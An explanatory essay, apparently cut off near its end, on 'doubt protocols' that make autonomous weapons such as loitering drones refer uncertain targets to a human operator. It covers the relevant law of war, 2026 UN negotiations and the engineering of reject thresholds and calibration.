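# Doubt protocols: how an autonomous system should defer to a human when it is uncertain, and whether it reliably does

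## What is a doubt protocol?

A doubt protocol is a rule that makes an autonomous system withhold an action and refer the case to a human when the system's uncertainty passes a set limit. It can apply to a driverless car, a program that reads medical scans or a software agent that moves money. Most of the debate concerns weapons that pick their own targets, where a mistake can kill people.

Some loitering munitions are small drones that circle above a battlefield and dive into armoured vehicles. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, analyses a hypothetical weapon of this type in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). We can add a complication to his case. The drone's software classifies whatever the camera picks up as a tank, armoured carrier, lorry, bus or car, but a vehicle that fits none of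 these categories comes down a farm road. It runs on tracks and has steel plate around the cab, but it carries no gun and is pulling a trailer. It could be an army engineering vehicle, or a bulldozer that villagers have plated against shell fragments and are using to get their families out.

What the drone does next depends on five choices made before launch. The *trigger* is the measured signal and threshold that stop the attack and start a referral. For example, the software might score its best guess between 0 and 1 and hold off whenever the score is below 0.95. The *holding action* is what the drone does while it waits for an answer. It can climb and keep circling, which drains the battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down, or it can break off and lose the vehicle. The *message* sends the case to the operator, the human who has to decide it. A picture, a location and the reason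 for the doubt help the operator more than a flashing light does. The *default on silence* determines what the drone does if no answer comes, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link or the operator is busy with another drone. The *record* stores what the sensors picked up, what the software computed and what the operator answered, so that investigators can later check whether the threshold was in the right place.

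The phrase "doubt protocol" has no settled definition in the literature. Lawyers write about doubt and engineers write about rejecting or deferring a case, but neither term covers everything the protocol needs to include. Here it means a rule, written before deployment, that specifies five things: which signal stops the system from acting and at what level, what the system does while it waits, what it sends to the operator, what it does if no answer arrives in time, and what it stores. A rule missing any of these is incomplete. For example, if a drone's rule doesn't specify what to do when no answer arrives, the drone will do whatever its programmers happened to write for a lost connection.

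Official policy contains something close to this. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 wording of this rule mentioned only time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) interprets that wording as extending human judgement past the design stage, on which the rest of the directive concentrates. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the geographic limit is new. He also notes that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" in this behaviour, where it once had to "ensure" it, and calls this a softer requirement.

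The directive supplies a kind of trigger and a default, which is that the weapon may not continue without human input. It doesn't specify what level of uncertainty should activate the rule. A more serious problem is that the rule takes effect only if the weapon detects that something has gone wrong. If a drone's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the drone is still within every limit by its own measurements.

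*Meaningful human command* (2023) comes closer to the message and the record. It suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could compress the uneventful hours and draw a human's attention to moments of change or ambiguity. Trumbull's own remedies for uncertainty come before launch. In his example, a commander flies the drone at night, when school buses are empty, programs it to stay 500 feet away from schools, and fits a smaller munition where civilians may be near. These steps are sensible and may prevent more harm than any clever software, but they don't address the case of the vehicle on the farm road.

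### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. A drone programmed to attack any armoured vehicles it finds is therefore autonomous, even though a human chose the category.

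The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* adds that sensor information triggers the strike when it matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Landmines also fit this definition. The paper describes present practice as fairly cautious, because militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervising in real time. Using a loitering drone over farmland departs from that practice, and unfamiliar vehicles turn up in such places.

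Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command* (a later work than the one on logbooks with the same main title), call the American definition of the term the most commonly cited but note that none is universally accepted. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and contrast it with a narrower, "demanding" one. A strict definition can be convenient, as when Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood also report that a UN expert group has now agreed on wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely follows the American text and adds loss of life. They find even this too broad, because debris from a destroyed missile can kill people on the ground. Tan (2026), in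 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap.

The standard view is the useful one for doubt protocols because it depends on whether the weapon can strike without human approval. A weapon with a doubt protocol still counts as autonomous, because the drone attacks the clear cases by itself. Sari (2026) argues that target selection happens in several stages, as people and machines narrow a pool of candidates, and that definitions should rest on the division of labour between operator and system. In those terms, a doubt protocol returns part of the narrowing to the operator after launch.

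### Approval, veto and ban

Many writers classify weapons by the human's relation to "the loop" of decision and action. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a weapon with a human *in* the loop uses force only on a human command, one with a human *on* the loop acts by itself but a human can override it, and one with a human *out of* the loop needs no human input. A doubt protocol doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the drone moves between them from one vehicle to the next.

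When a human must approve every action, the operator reviews the obvious tank as well as the doubtful bulldozer. This may be safer, but an operator who approves a long run of obvious cases can start pressing the button by reflex and then, according to the same work, exercises little if any judgement over the use of force. A doubt protocol refers fewer cases, in the hope that the operator will give each one more attention. Approving every action also requires a working radio link for every strike, while a doubt protocol requires one only for the doubtful strikes, which explains much of its appeal to people who expect jamming.

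Under a human veto, an attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so the operator has to raise any doubts, whereas a doubt protocol is supposed to make the machine raise them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, objects to vetoes in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. It argues that operators under time pressure neglect ambiguity, suppress doubt, favour the evidence in front of them and ignore the evidence they lack. Its example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. One case cannot show how often vetoes fail, but this one does show how they fail, which is that the operator has to question a machine's recommendation quickly.

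American practice may be moving toward the veto. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reported in June 2026 that revised US targeting doctrine envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Under a fixed ban, designers or commanders rule out certain targets or places in advance, and the system must not attack them however confident it is. Trumbull's 500-foot margin around schools is a good ban of this kind because it depends on a map, not on recognising anything. A rule against attacking buses is weaker because it fails whenever the software mislabels a bus. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, however well they measure their own uncertainty.

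These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator falls asleep. A drone that needs approval attacks nothing, while one subject only to a veto attacks everything its software selects. A ban applies whether or not the operator is awake. Under a doubt protocol, the drone attacks the clear cases, and whether it attacks the bulldozer depends on the default on silence. If that default is to attack, the operator has only a veto in the uncertain cases, where a veto is most dangerous.

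### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of doubt

The software that sorts the vehicles into categories is a *classifier*. Engineers build it by showing a program many labelled examples and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. For each new image, it typically produces a number for every category, and the numbers add up to 1. The highest is its *confidence score*. This score is the output of a calculation, and only testing can show whether a score of 0.97 for "tank" means a 97 per cent chance that the object is a tank.

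*Calibration* is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier correctly identifies about nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9. Calibration depends on both the classifier and where it is used, as an example from Trumbull helps to show. He imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In a district with 100 armoured vehicles and 10 school buses, it would attack 99 of the vehicles and one bus, so 99 of its 100 attacks would strike what the operator intended. In a district with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, the same drone, unchanged, would attack about 10 of each. If the software gave each attack a score of 0.99, that score would be accurate in the first district but far too high in the second, where only about half the attacks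 would be correct.

A *deferral* is one instance of handing a decision to a human. Each time the drone attacks a bus, that is a *missed deferral*, because the system acted on a case it should have referred. A *needless deferral* occurs when the drone refers a tank that it would have classified correctly. Engineers use *coverage* for the share of cases that the system decides without a human. A designer can eliminate missed deferrals by referring every case, but coverage then falls to zero and the drone is in effect remote-controlled. The Department of Defense rules out that solution in its glossary, which says explicitly that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

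A system can be in doubt because the evidence is ambiguous or because it lacks relevant training, and the two call for different remedies. Researchers call the first kind of doubt aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a vehicle may be half hidden in dust, with the visible half could belong to either a tank or a lorry. If the classifier has already learned from thousands of examples of both, more training would not help much, but a second look from another angle might. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. A classifier that was never trained on plated bulldozers may not recognise one even in full sunlight, and more photographs of the same bulldozer would not help. Resolving the doubt would take examples of such vehicles or a human who knows what one is.

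Lack of relevant training is an especially serious problem in *novel conditions*, meaning inputs or settings unlike those in the training and test data. Engineers call such inputs "out of distribution". War produces many of them, partly because the enemy has a reason to create them. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the factors that make these systems inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

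The opening case optimistically assumed that the software would detect that the vehicle fitted no category. An ordinary classifier has no option for "none of these". Its scores must add up to 1 whatever is in view, so it may well label the bulldozer an armoured carrier with a score of 0.97, which is above the threshold, and the trigger won't fire. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because calibration is an average over many cases, and a classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong about the one vehicle of a kind that wasn't in its training data.

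### Where the idea comes from

The oldest technical source is the reject option in pattern recognition. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who was working on machines that read printed characters, analysed a machine that could decline to name a character when a wrong guess would be worse than passing it to someone else. The law of war has a similar rule, developed separately, that people and ordinarily civilian objects are presumed civilian when their status is in doubt. The engineering rule leaves the designer to decide how serious a mistake is, while the legal rule treats mistaking a civilian for a military target as worse than the reverse.

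The third source is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes an open problem in this field called *inductive ambiguity identification*, where induction means drawing a general rule from examples. The problem is how to train a system to detect cases in which the training data leave the right classification badly underdetermined, and to notify people of them.

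The drone example shows what "underdetermined" means. Suppose that every armoured vehicle in the training photographs has tracks, steel plate and a gun, and that no civilian vehicle has any of these. The rules "a target has a gun" and "a target has tracks and plate" both classify every photograph correctly, so the photographs give no reason to prefer either. A classifier may end up with something like the second rule for reasons that nobody chose. On the farm road, the two rules give different answers. A system that had kept both could detect the disagreement and refer the case to a human. A system that had kept only the second would have made no errors in testing and would attack with high confidence.

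Chow's analysis doesn't cover this case, because it starts from known probabilities and nobody has supplied any for the bulldozer. Keeping every rule that fits doesn't solve the problem either. There are so many such rules, including some based on irrelevant features (a target is anything photographed under a grey sky), that at least two will give different answers for almost any new image, and the drone will refer almost everything to a human. If the designers keep only the rules that look reasonable to them, they may discard the correct one, and the remaining rules can then all give the same wrong answer.

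To work on the farm road, the trigger has to fire for a vehicle that is missing from the training images, but the signal that fires it is learned from those images. This raises the question of whether a system can detect when its training does not cover what it encounters.

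## What does the law of war require when a target's status is in doubt?

The law of war has rules for attackers who are unsure what a target is, though no treaty mentions classifiers or confidence scores. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mostly to wars between states. It allows attacks on enemy fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage.

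### The treaty's rules on doubt

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The rule for objects, in Article 52(3), is narrower. It applies only to those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship, and an attacker in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

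The rule on objects fits the farm road case poorly because it covers doubt about how the enemy is using an object, while the operator doesn't know what the object is. The presumption protects the vehicle if it is a villager's bulldozer, but not if it is an army engineering vehicle, which is a military objective whatever it is towing. The people in the cab and the trailer are better protected, because nobody has established who they are and Article 50(1) presumes, without any similar condition, that people are civilians when their status is in doubt.

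Article 57(2)(a) fills much of this gap. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An operator who can't tell a civilian bulldozer from a military engineering vehicle has not verified the target, even if it turns out to be military.

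Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack under way if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Suspension is the closest thing in the treaty to a deferral. The provision doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. A pilot can see the mistake and change course, but a drone whose software has labelled a bulldozer an armoured carrier has no signal that anything is wrong, and its operator may not be watching.

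Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are out of the fight because they are prisoners, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article contains no presumption for doubtful cases, but it protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker's honest belief that a man was still fighting doesn't by itself make the attack lawful. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes this to mean that a combat system must either recognise such people or operate under limits that keep it from attacking them.

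### Which states these rules bind

More than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. Those states are still subject to customary law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

The duty to verify targets is well established in customary law. The ICRC's 2005 study lists it as Rule 16, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) also treats it as custom. The ICRC's study also includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack and the protection of people who are out of the fight, and it applies all three rules to civil wars. When a person's status is in doubt, the study calls for a careful assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and adds that a fighter can't automatically attack anyone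 who looks dubious. It doesn't, however, restate the treaty's presumption as a separate rule.

States outside the protocol are careful to maintain this distinction. At the UN weapons talks in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said his country accepted the word "must" in the group's text only as a reference to obligations that each state already had, according to a UN transcript. He said that accepting the word did not mean acknowledging settled custom.

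### How much doubt is enough

Read literally, Article 50(1) protects a person whenever there is any doubt. Few armies could fight under that rule, because there is some doubt about almost every target that isn't firing.

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it attached a statement that the presumption for persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. Britain also stated that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. France made a similar statement about troops and the military situation in 2001.

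The American position has moved further. Earlier editions of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the department replaced that passage with one under which commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A commander can still overcome this presumption with information well short of certainty. The manual is the department's own guidance, so the department can change the passage again without an act of Congress or the consent of any other state.

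Courts have used a test of reasonable belief. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a soldier may not attack a person when it would be unreasonable to believe the person is a combatant, given the circumstances and the information available.

Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue that no single level of certainty can apply to every attack. A reasonable attacker accepts more uncertainty when the target matters greatly and a mistake would do limited harm, and less when the reverse is true. This describes how commanders reason, but it makes the rule easier to bend, since the person who estimates the target's importance is usually the one who wants to attack it.

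None of these tests sets a numerical threshold. An engineer who sets a drone's threshold at 0.95 can't cite an article or manual that makes 0.95 lawful and 0.90 unlawful. If Schmitt and Schauss are right, using a single threshold for every vehicle is a mistake, because the same score could justify an attack on a missile launcher in open desert but not on a lorry near a market.

### What asking a human changes

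On all of these readings, an attacker who is still in enough doubt must not attack. A doubt protocol instead refers the uncertain case to another decision-maker. If an operator can't tell any more from the drone's picture of the bulldozer than the software could, the legal position is unchanged and there is less time to decide.

The result of referring doubtful targets to a human depends on how well the operator can identify them. Suppose a drone finds 20 doubtful vehicles, of which 12 are military and 8 civilian. With no protocol, it attacks all 20. If its rule is to break off when in doubt, it attacks none. If it refers all 20 to an operator who can't tell them apart and approves half at random, the attacks destroy six military vehicles and four civilian ones on average. With an operator who judges nine in ten correctly, they destroy about eleven military vehicles and one civilian one.

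Deferring to an operator saves civilians compared with attacking regardless of doubt, even when the operator is guessing. But it can only add attacks compared with breaking off, and an operator who guesses adds unlawful risks along with the military gains. A drone that breaks off when in doubt already complies with the presumption, so a designer who wants only to comply doesn't need an operator. The reason to defer is to recover lawful attacks that a cautious machine would have abandoned, which works only if the operator adds information or judgement.

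That argument assumes the amount of doubt is fixed, but Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to find out what the target is. If an operator is within reach and might recognise the vehicle, asking him is a feasible step, and a commander who disabled the query to save time could be in breach. Deferral is therefore part of verification, and under the British statement, the presumption applies only to doubt that remains afterwards. The operator may approve the attack only if his own assessment has resolved the doubt, and the doubt remains if he does not answer.

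Nor does the operator always need new information. A classifier's low score doesn't by itself establish legal doubt, which depends on what a reasonable person would believe. The software may give a tank under camouflage netting a score of 0.6 when any tank crewman would recognise it from the same picture. A high score doesn't remove legal doubt either. A commander who knows that the training images contained no bulldozers and that villagers in the district are driving them has reason to doubt a score of 0.97, as he would in Trumbull's imagined district full of school buses. Someone who had good reason to distrust the trigger can't use its failure to activate as a defence.

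The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon that can't keep within its intended limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. This resembles the treaty's choice between cancelling and suspending an attack, but the treaty's presumptions apply whenever somebody's status is in doubt, even if the weapon is within its limits. The US clause also sets no standard for the operator's input, so pressing "continue" without verifying anything counts as input.

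The requirement first appeared in the directive's original edition of November 2012, and its present wording dates from the January 2023 edition. Sari still cites the 2023 edition as current in a paper with source checks from August 2026. The directive is internal policy, so it sets out what the department expects of American commanders and creates no obligation for anyone else.

### Before launch or after it

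A commander who sends out a loitering drone knows the kind of target it will attack, but not the specific target. Lawyers disagree about whether he can comply with Article 57 at that point, and how far a doubt protocol can help satisfy the law depends on the answer.

The ICRC holds that humans have to judge the lawfulness of attacks and can't delegate this to a machine, so a commander must assess in advance every strike that an autonomous weapon might carry out, over the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. He has to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits. It wants a treaty to restrict the types of target, the duration, scale and area of operation, and use where civilians are present, and to require human supervision with the means to intervene in time. It would also ban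 autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow autonomous attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, because other objects become military objectives through their use and can stop being so. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank's status doesn't change like this, so a commander can judge it hours ahead. The ban on targeting people follows from similar reasoning, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk unlawful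 killings.

These limits would prevent many doubtful cases. A drone confined to open sea would never encounter the bulldozer. But a limit on types of target, like the rule against attacking buses, works only if the software labels objects correctly. Software that mistakes the bulldozer for an armoured carrier will classify it as a military objective by nature.

Wood reads the treaty as regulating how people use weapons and seldom condemning a weapon as such. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the treaty requires. Whether a drone attack is indiscriminate depends on where and how the attacker uses the drone. Wood argues that in a war between regular armies, much of the work of identifying targets is recognising equipment, which machines can do.

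Wood also discusses a case much like the farm road. An anti-tank weapon used where civilians drive heavy construction vehicles may hit some of them because of how it selects targets. In Wood's view, this doesn't make the weapon itself unlawful. It may make a particular use unlawful, but perhaps not if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive.

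This answers critics who would condemn every autonomous weapon because it sometimes errs, since the law has never required perfection of soldiers either. But the argument depends on the commander being able to estimate the errors beforehand, and Wood expects mistaken strikes to be "fairly predictable" only so long as the systems are reliable. A commander who knows that there are yellow excavators in the valley can weigh the risk to them, but not the risk to bulldozers that villagers plated with metal last week, if neither he nor the manufacturer anticipated them. Proportionality was written for bystanders who die when a missile hits a tank. Stretching it to cover a family that the drone misidentifies as the tank also replaces the duty to verify each target with a tolerable rate of error.

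A wartime court judges a soldier by the information reasonably available to him at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic rule after a German general tried at Nuremberg. Wood applies this to people who are out of the fight. Infantry clearing a trench are held to a higher standard than a pilot overhead because they can see and hear that a man is helpless. By the same logic, an operator who receives a clear picture and a warning would be held to a higher standard than one who receives nothing. An army could thus reduce its operators' legal risk by building drones that never flag doubt. The duty to take every feasible precaution weighs against this, although what is feasible during an attack depends on what the army chose to build.

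Sari disagrees with the ICRC about timing. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and picking out the particular person or object to attack (individuation). A commander who launches a drone to look for armoured vehicles has chosen a category, but there is no individual target yet. Sari concludes that the duty to verify applies to the actual vehicle and that nobody can fully meet it at launch. Nobody can fully assess proportionality at launch either, because an attacker has to establish that a target is military before weighing its value against civilian harm.

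Of the three positions, this one gives a doubt protocol the largest role. If part of the duty remains after launch, a referral lets a human carry out that part for a doubtful vehicle. The operator can question the reliability of the drone's score and decide what the vehicle legally is, while the drone supplies the image and tracks the individual target. But in clear cases no human reviews the target, and the machine's match against a target profile must replace whatever the commander couldn't verify beforehand. Sari thinks this bears directly on the ICRC's claim that legal assessments may never be passed to a machine. If his account of the duty is correct, either the machine performs part of the verification or the attack goes ahead without that part.

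I would not treat the disagreement as a reason to choose between limits and referrals.

Limits on where and when a drone operates reduce the number of doubtful vehicles it encounters, and they work even when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. Referring cases to a human can help only when the software detects the doubt.

### What states agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a report listing elements for a possible agreement. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the report as non-binding.

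The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the contents a week later at a preparatory meeting, which is recorded in a machine-made transcript titled the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement, some detail on how people should exercise them, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. He mentioned no separate rule for when a weapon is uncertain.

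Before the adoption, the chair also stated for the record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, whether the description applies depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. It applies if people choose a category of target and the system picks the individual targets within it, so it covers a drone with a doubt protocol.

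The text lost some of its most relevant provisions before adoption. According to the ICRC, the July draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the day before adoption, Peru's delegate was still praising the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile's regretted that explainability no longer had equal standing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four terms, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. A reliability requirement would have given states grounds to ask for evidence that a weapon's doubt protocol works.

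Governments also disagree about what the surviving words mean. In March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form. Türkiye stated that the text does not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use and leaves room for autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised. A doubt protocol would satisfy all of these readings, but a weapon that never consults a human after launch would also satisfy at least the Turkish one.

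In November the full conference gave the expert group two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, gives 2028 as the target date. Until then, each military must decide for itself how much uncertainty should stop a weapon, and the treaty articles set no numerical threshold.

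## When should the system defer instead of acting?

The law requires an attacker in doubt to hold fire but sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Engineers have a rule for calculating one from how bad each possible outcome would be.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the drone's software has labelled a vehicle an armoured carrier, and the label has probability p of being right. The loss from attacking is zero if the label is right and c if it is wrong. Asking the operator carries a loss of d in either case, because the drone uses battery while it waits and the operator has to stop and look.

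An attack goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Attacking is cheaper than asking when

(1 − p) × c < d

Dividing by c and rearranging gives

p > 1 − d/c

This is Chow's rule. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Highleyman (1962) describes the simpler version used here, in which a right answer carries no penalty and a rejection carries a smaller penalty than an error. If the penalty for asking were as large as the penalty for a wrongful strike, the threshold would be zero and the drone would never ask.

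The threshold for attacking depends only on how many times as bad a wrongful strike is as a question. If it is 1,000 times as bad, d/c is 0.001 and the drone should attack only when p is above 0.999. Conversely, any threshold t implies a ratio of 1/(1 − t). The drone on the farm road had a threshold of 0.95, which implies a ratio of 20. An engineer who picked 0.95 because it is familiar from statistics has decided, probably without noticing, that killing a family on a trailer is 20 times as bad as interrupting an operator.

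Chow's rule compares acting with asking, but a drone can also break off. Suppose that letting a genuine target go is 20 times as bad as asking a question. If p is the probability that the target is genuine, the expected loss is 20p for breaking off, 1,000(1 − p) for attacking and 1 for asking. If the operator always answers correctly, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.05 and 0.999. Below 0.05, the drone should break off without asking because the vehicle is very likely to be civilian. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the symmetrical form of this rule for two categories, in which the system answers at either end of the probability scale and rejects the cases in the middle.

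The middle band, where the drone asks a human, can disappear. If the enemy is likely to shoot the drone down while it waits, asking may be as bad as losing the target, and is then never the best choice. With the same numbers, the drone should then attack above a probability of about 0.98 and break off below it. It now attacks some vehicles that it would have referred to a human if waiting were safer.

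### Who sets the costs

Somebody has to decide that the ratio is 1,000 and not 20, and mathematics can't make that choice. The ratio is the number of delays and interruptions an army will accept to avoid killing one group of civilians by mistake. Choosing it is a moral judgement, even when the number is just a setting in a configuration file. Trumbull addresses his Lieber Institute article partly to the officials who set a weapon's performance parameters for its designers, and he holds that the legal judgements in an attack belong to humans and cannot pass to a machine. Those officials, and the commanders who use the weapon, are the right people to choose the ratio, but a programmer will choose it if they give no instruction.

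An army can use these trade-offs to justify more caution than the law requires, but not less. Attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, so if a reasonable person would still be in doubt at a confidence of 0.98, the drone must not attack at that confidence, however burdensome it is to ask a human.

The army partly controls d. If one operator supervises forty drones, each question takes him away from other work, so d rises, and under Chow's rule the system should attack less certain targets. The calculation is correct, but the army would be accepting more mistakes because of how it chose to staff the drones. An army that lowers its confidence thresholds for this reason should hire more operators or fly fewer drones.

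The costs also differ between vehicles. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost for each case, so the threshold varies by case. This fits Schmitt and Schauss's argument that no single level of certainty suits every attack.

### The same drone over two districts

Even with agreed costs, the rule needs a value for p, and p is not a property of the drone alone. Trumbull's hypothetical weapon, which recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes one school bus in ten for them, can be nearly always right in one district and right only half the time in another. If it flies over *a* armoured vehicles and *b* buses, the share of its "armoured vehicle" calls that are right is

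0.99a / (0.99a + 0.10b)

With equal numbers of each, about 91 per cent are right. With ten buses to every armoured vehicle, only about half are.

The drone is 9.9 times as likely to label an armoured vehicle "armoured" as it is to give a bus that label, so the label multiplies the odds that the vehicle is armoured by 9.9. If the two are equally common, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9.9:1. If buses are ten times as common, the odds rise from 1:10 to about 1:1. If a wrongful strike is 1,000 times as bad as asking a human, the drone needs a probability of 0.999, or odds of 999:1, before it attacks. The label would produce those odds only if armoured vehicles outnumbered buses by about 101 to one, so over almost any inhabited district the drone should never attack on its label alone.

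A drone with a finer score than a yes-or-no label can do better, but the score's meaning still depends on the surroundings. Suppose engineers calibrated the score on equal numbers of buses and armoured vehicles, and the drone flies where buses are ten times as common. A score of 0.999 meant odds of 999:1 that a vehicle was armoured on the test range, but in the new district it means about 100:1, or a probability of 0.99. To keep the same protection, the threshold has to rise to about 0.9999. The correction is simple, but it needs an estimate of local traffic, which the commander might have but the drone doesn't. It also assumes that buses in the new district look like those on the test range.

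Trumbull's precautions fit into the same calculation. Keeping the drone away from schools means it encounters fewer buses, which raises p. Flying at night reduces the harm a mistake does. Either precaution can protect civilians more than a modest improvement in the classifier would. How much doubt a given score should raise depends on where the drone is, so an engineer can't set the trigger once at the factory.

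### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow assumed that the relevant statistics were known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities cannot be obtained in practice and that error costs are usually unknown. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. With separate thresholds, a drone might need a higher score to attack an "armoured carrier" than to attack a "tank", because a plated bulldozer resembles an armoured carrier.

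*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system doesn't need to know the exact probability p that its answer is correct, only whether p is above the threshold for acting. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps little with weapons, because at a threshold of 0.999 the score has to separate vehicles that the software gets wrong once in 500 times from those it gets wrong once in 2,000, and measuring such low error rates takes a great deal of test data.

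Chow's rule also covers only one of the reasons to defer. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for cases where the classifier cannot recover the right answer, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs too unlike the training examples. A threshold on the classifier's confidence handles ambiguity. To handle novelty, designers typically put a separate filter in front of the classifier, which compares each image with the training data and refers the unusual ones. They can add this filter to an existing weapon without retraining the classifier. But because the filter shares no information with the classifier, it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes, and it will refer unusual-looking tanks that the classifier would have identified correctly. The cost argument applies to both kinds of rejection, but each needs its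 own threshold.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

If nobody can agree on the costs, designers can choose a maximum error rate instead. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, recommend this approach because meaningful costs are often hard to work out. They give the example of a car's autopilot that has to decide when to disengage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the goal as accepting the largest possible share of cases while keeping the error on accepted cases below a chosen limit.

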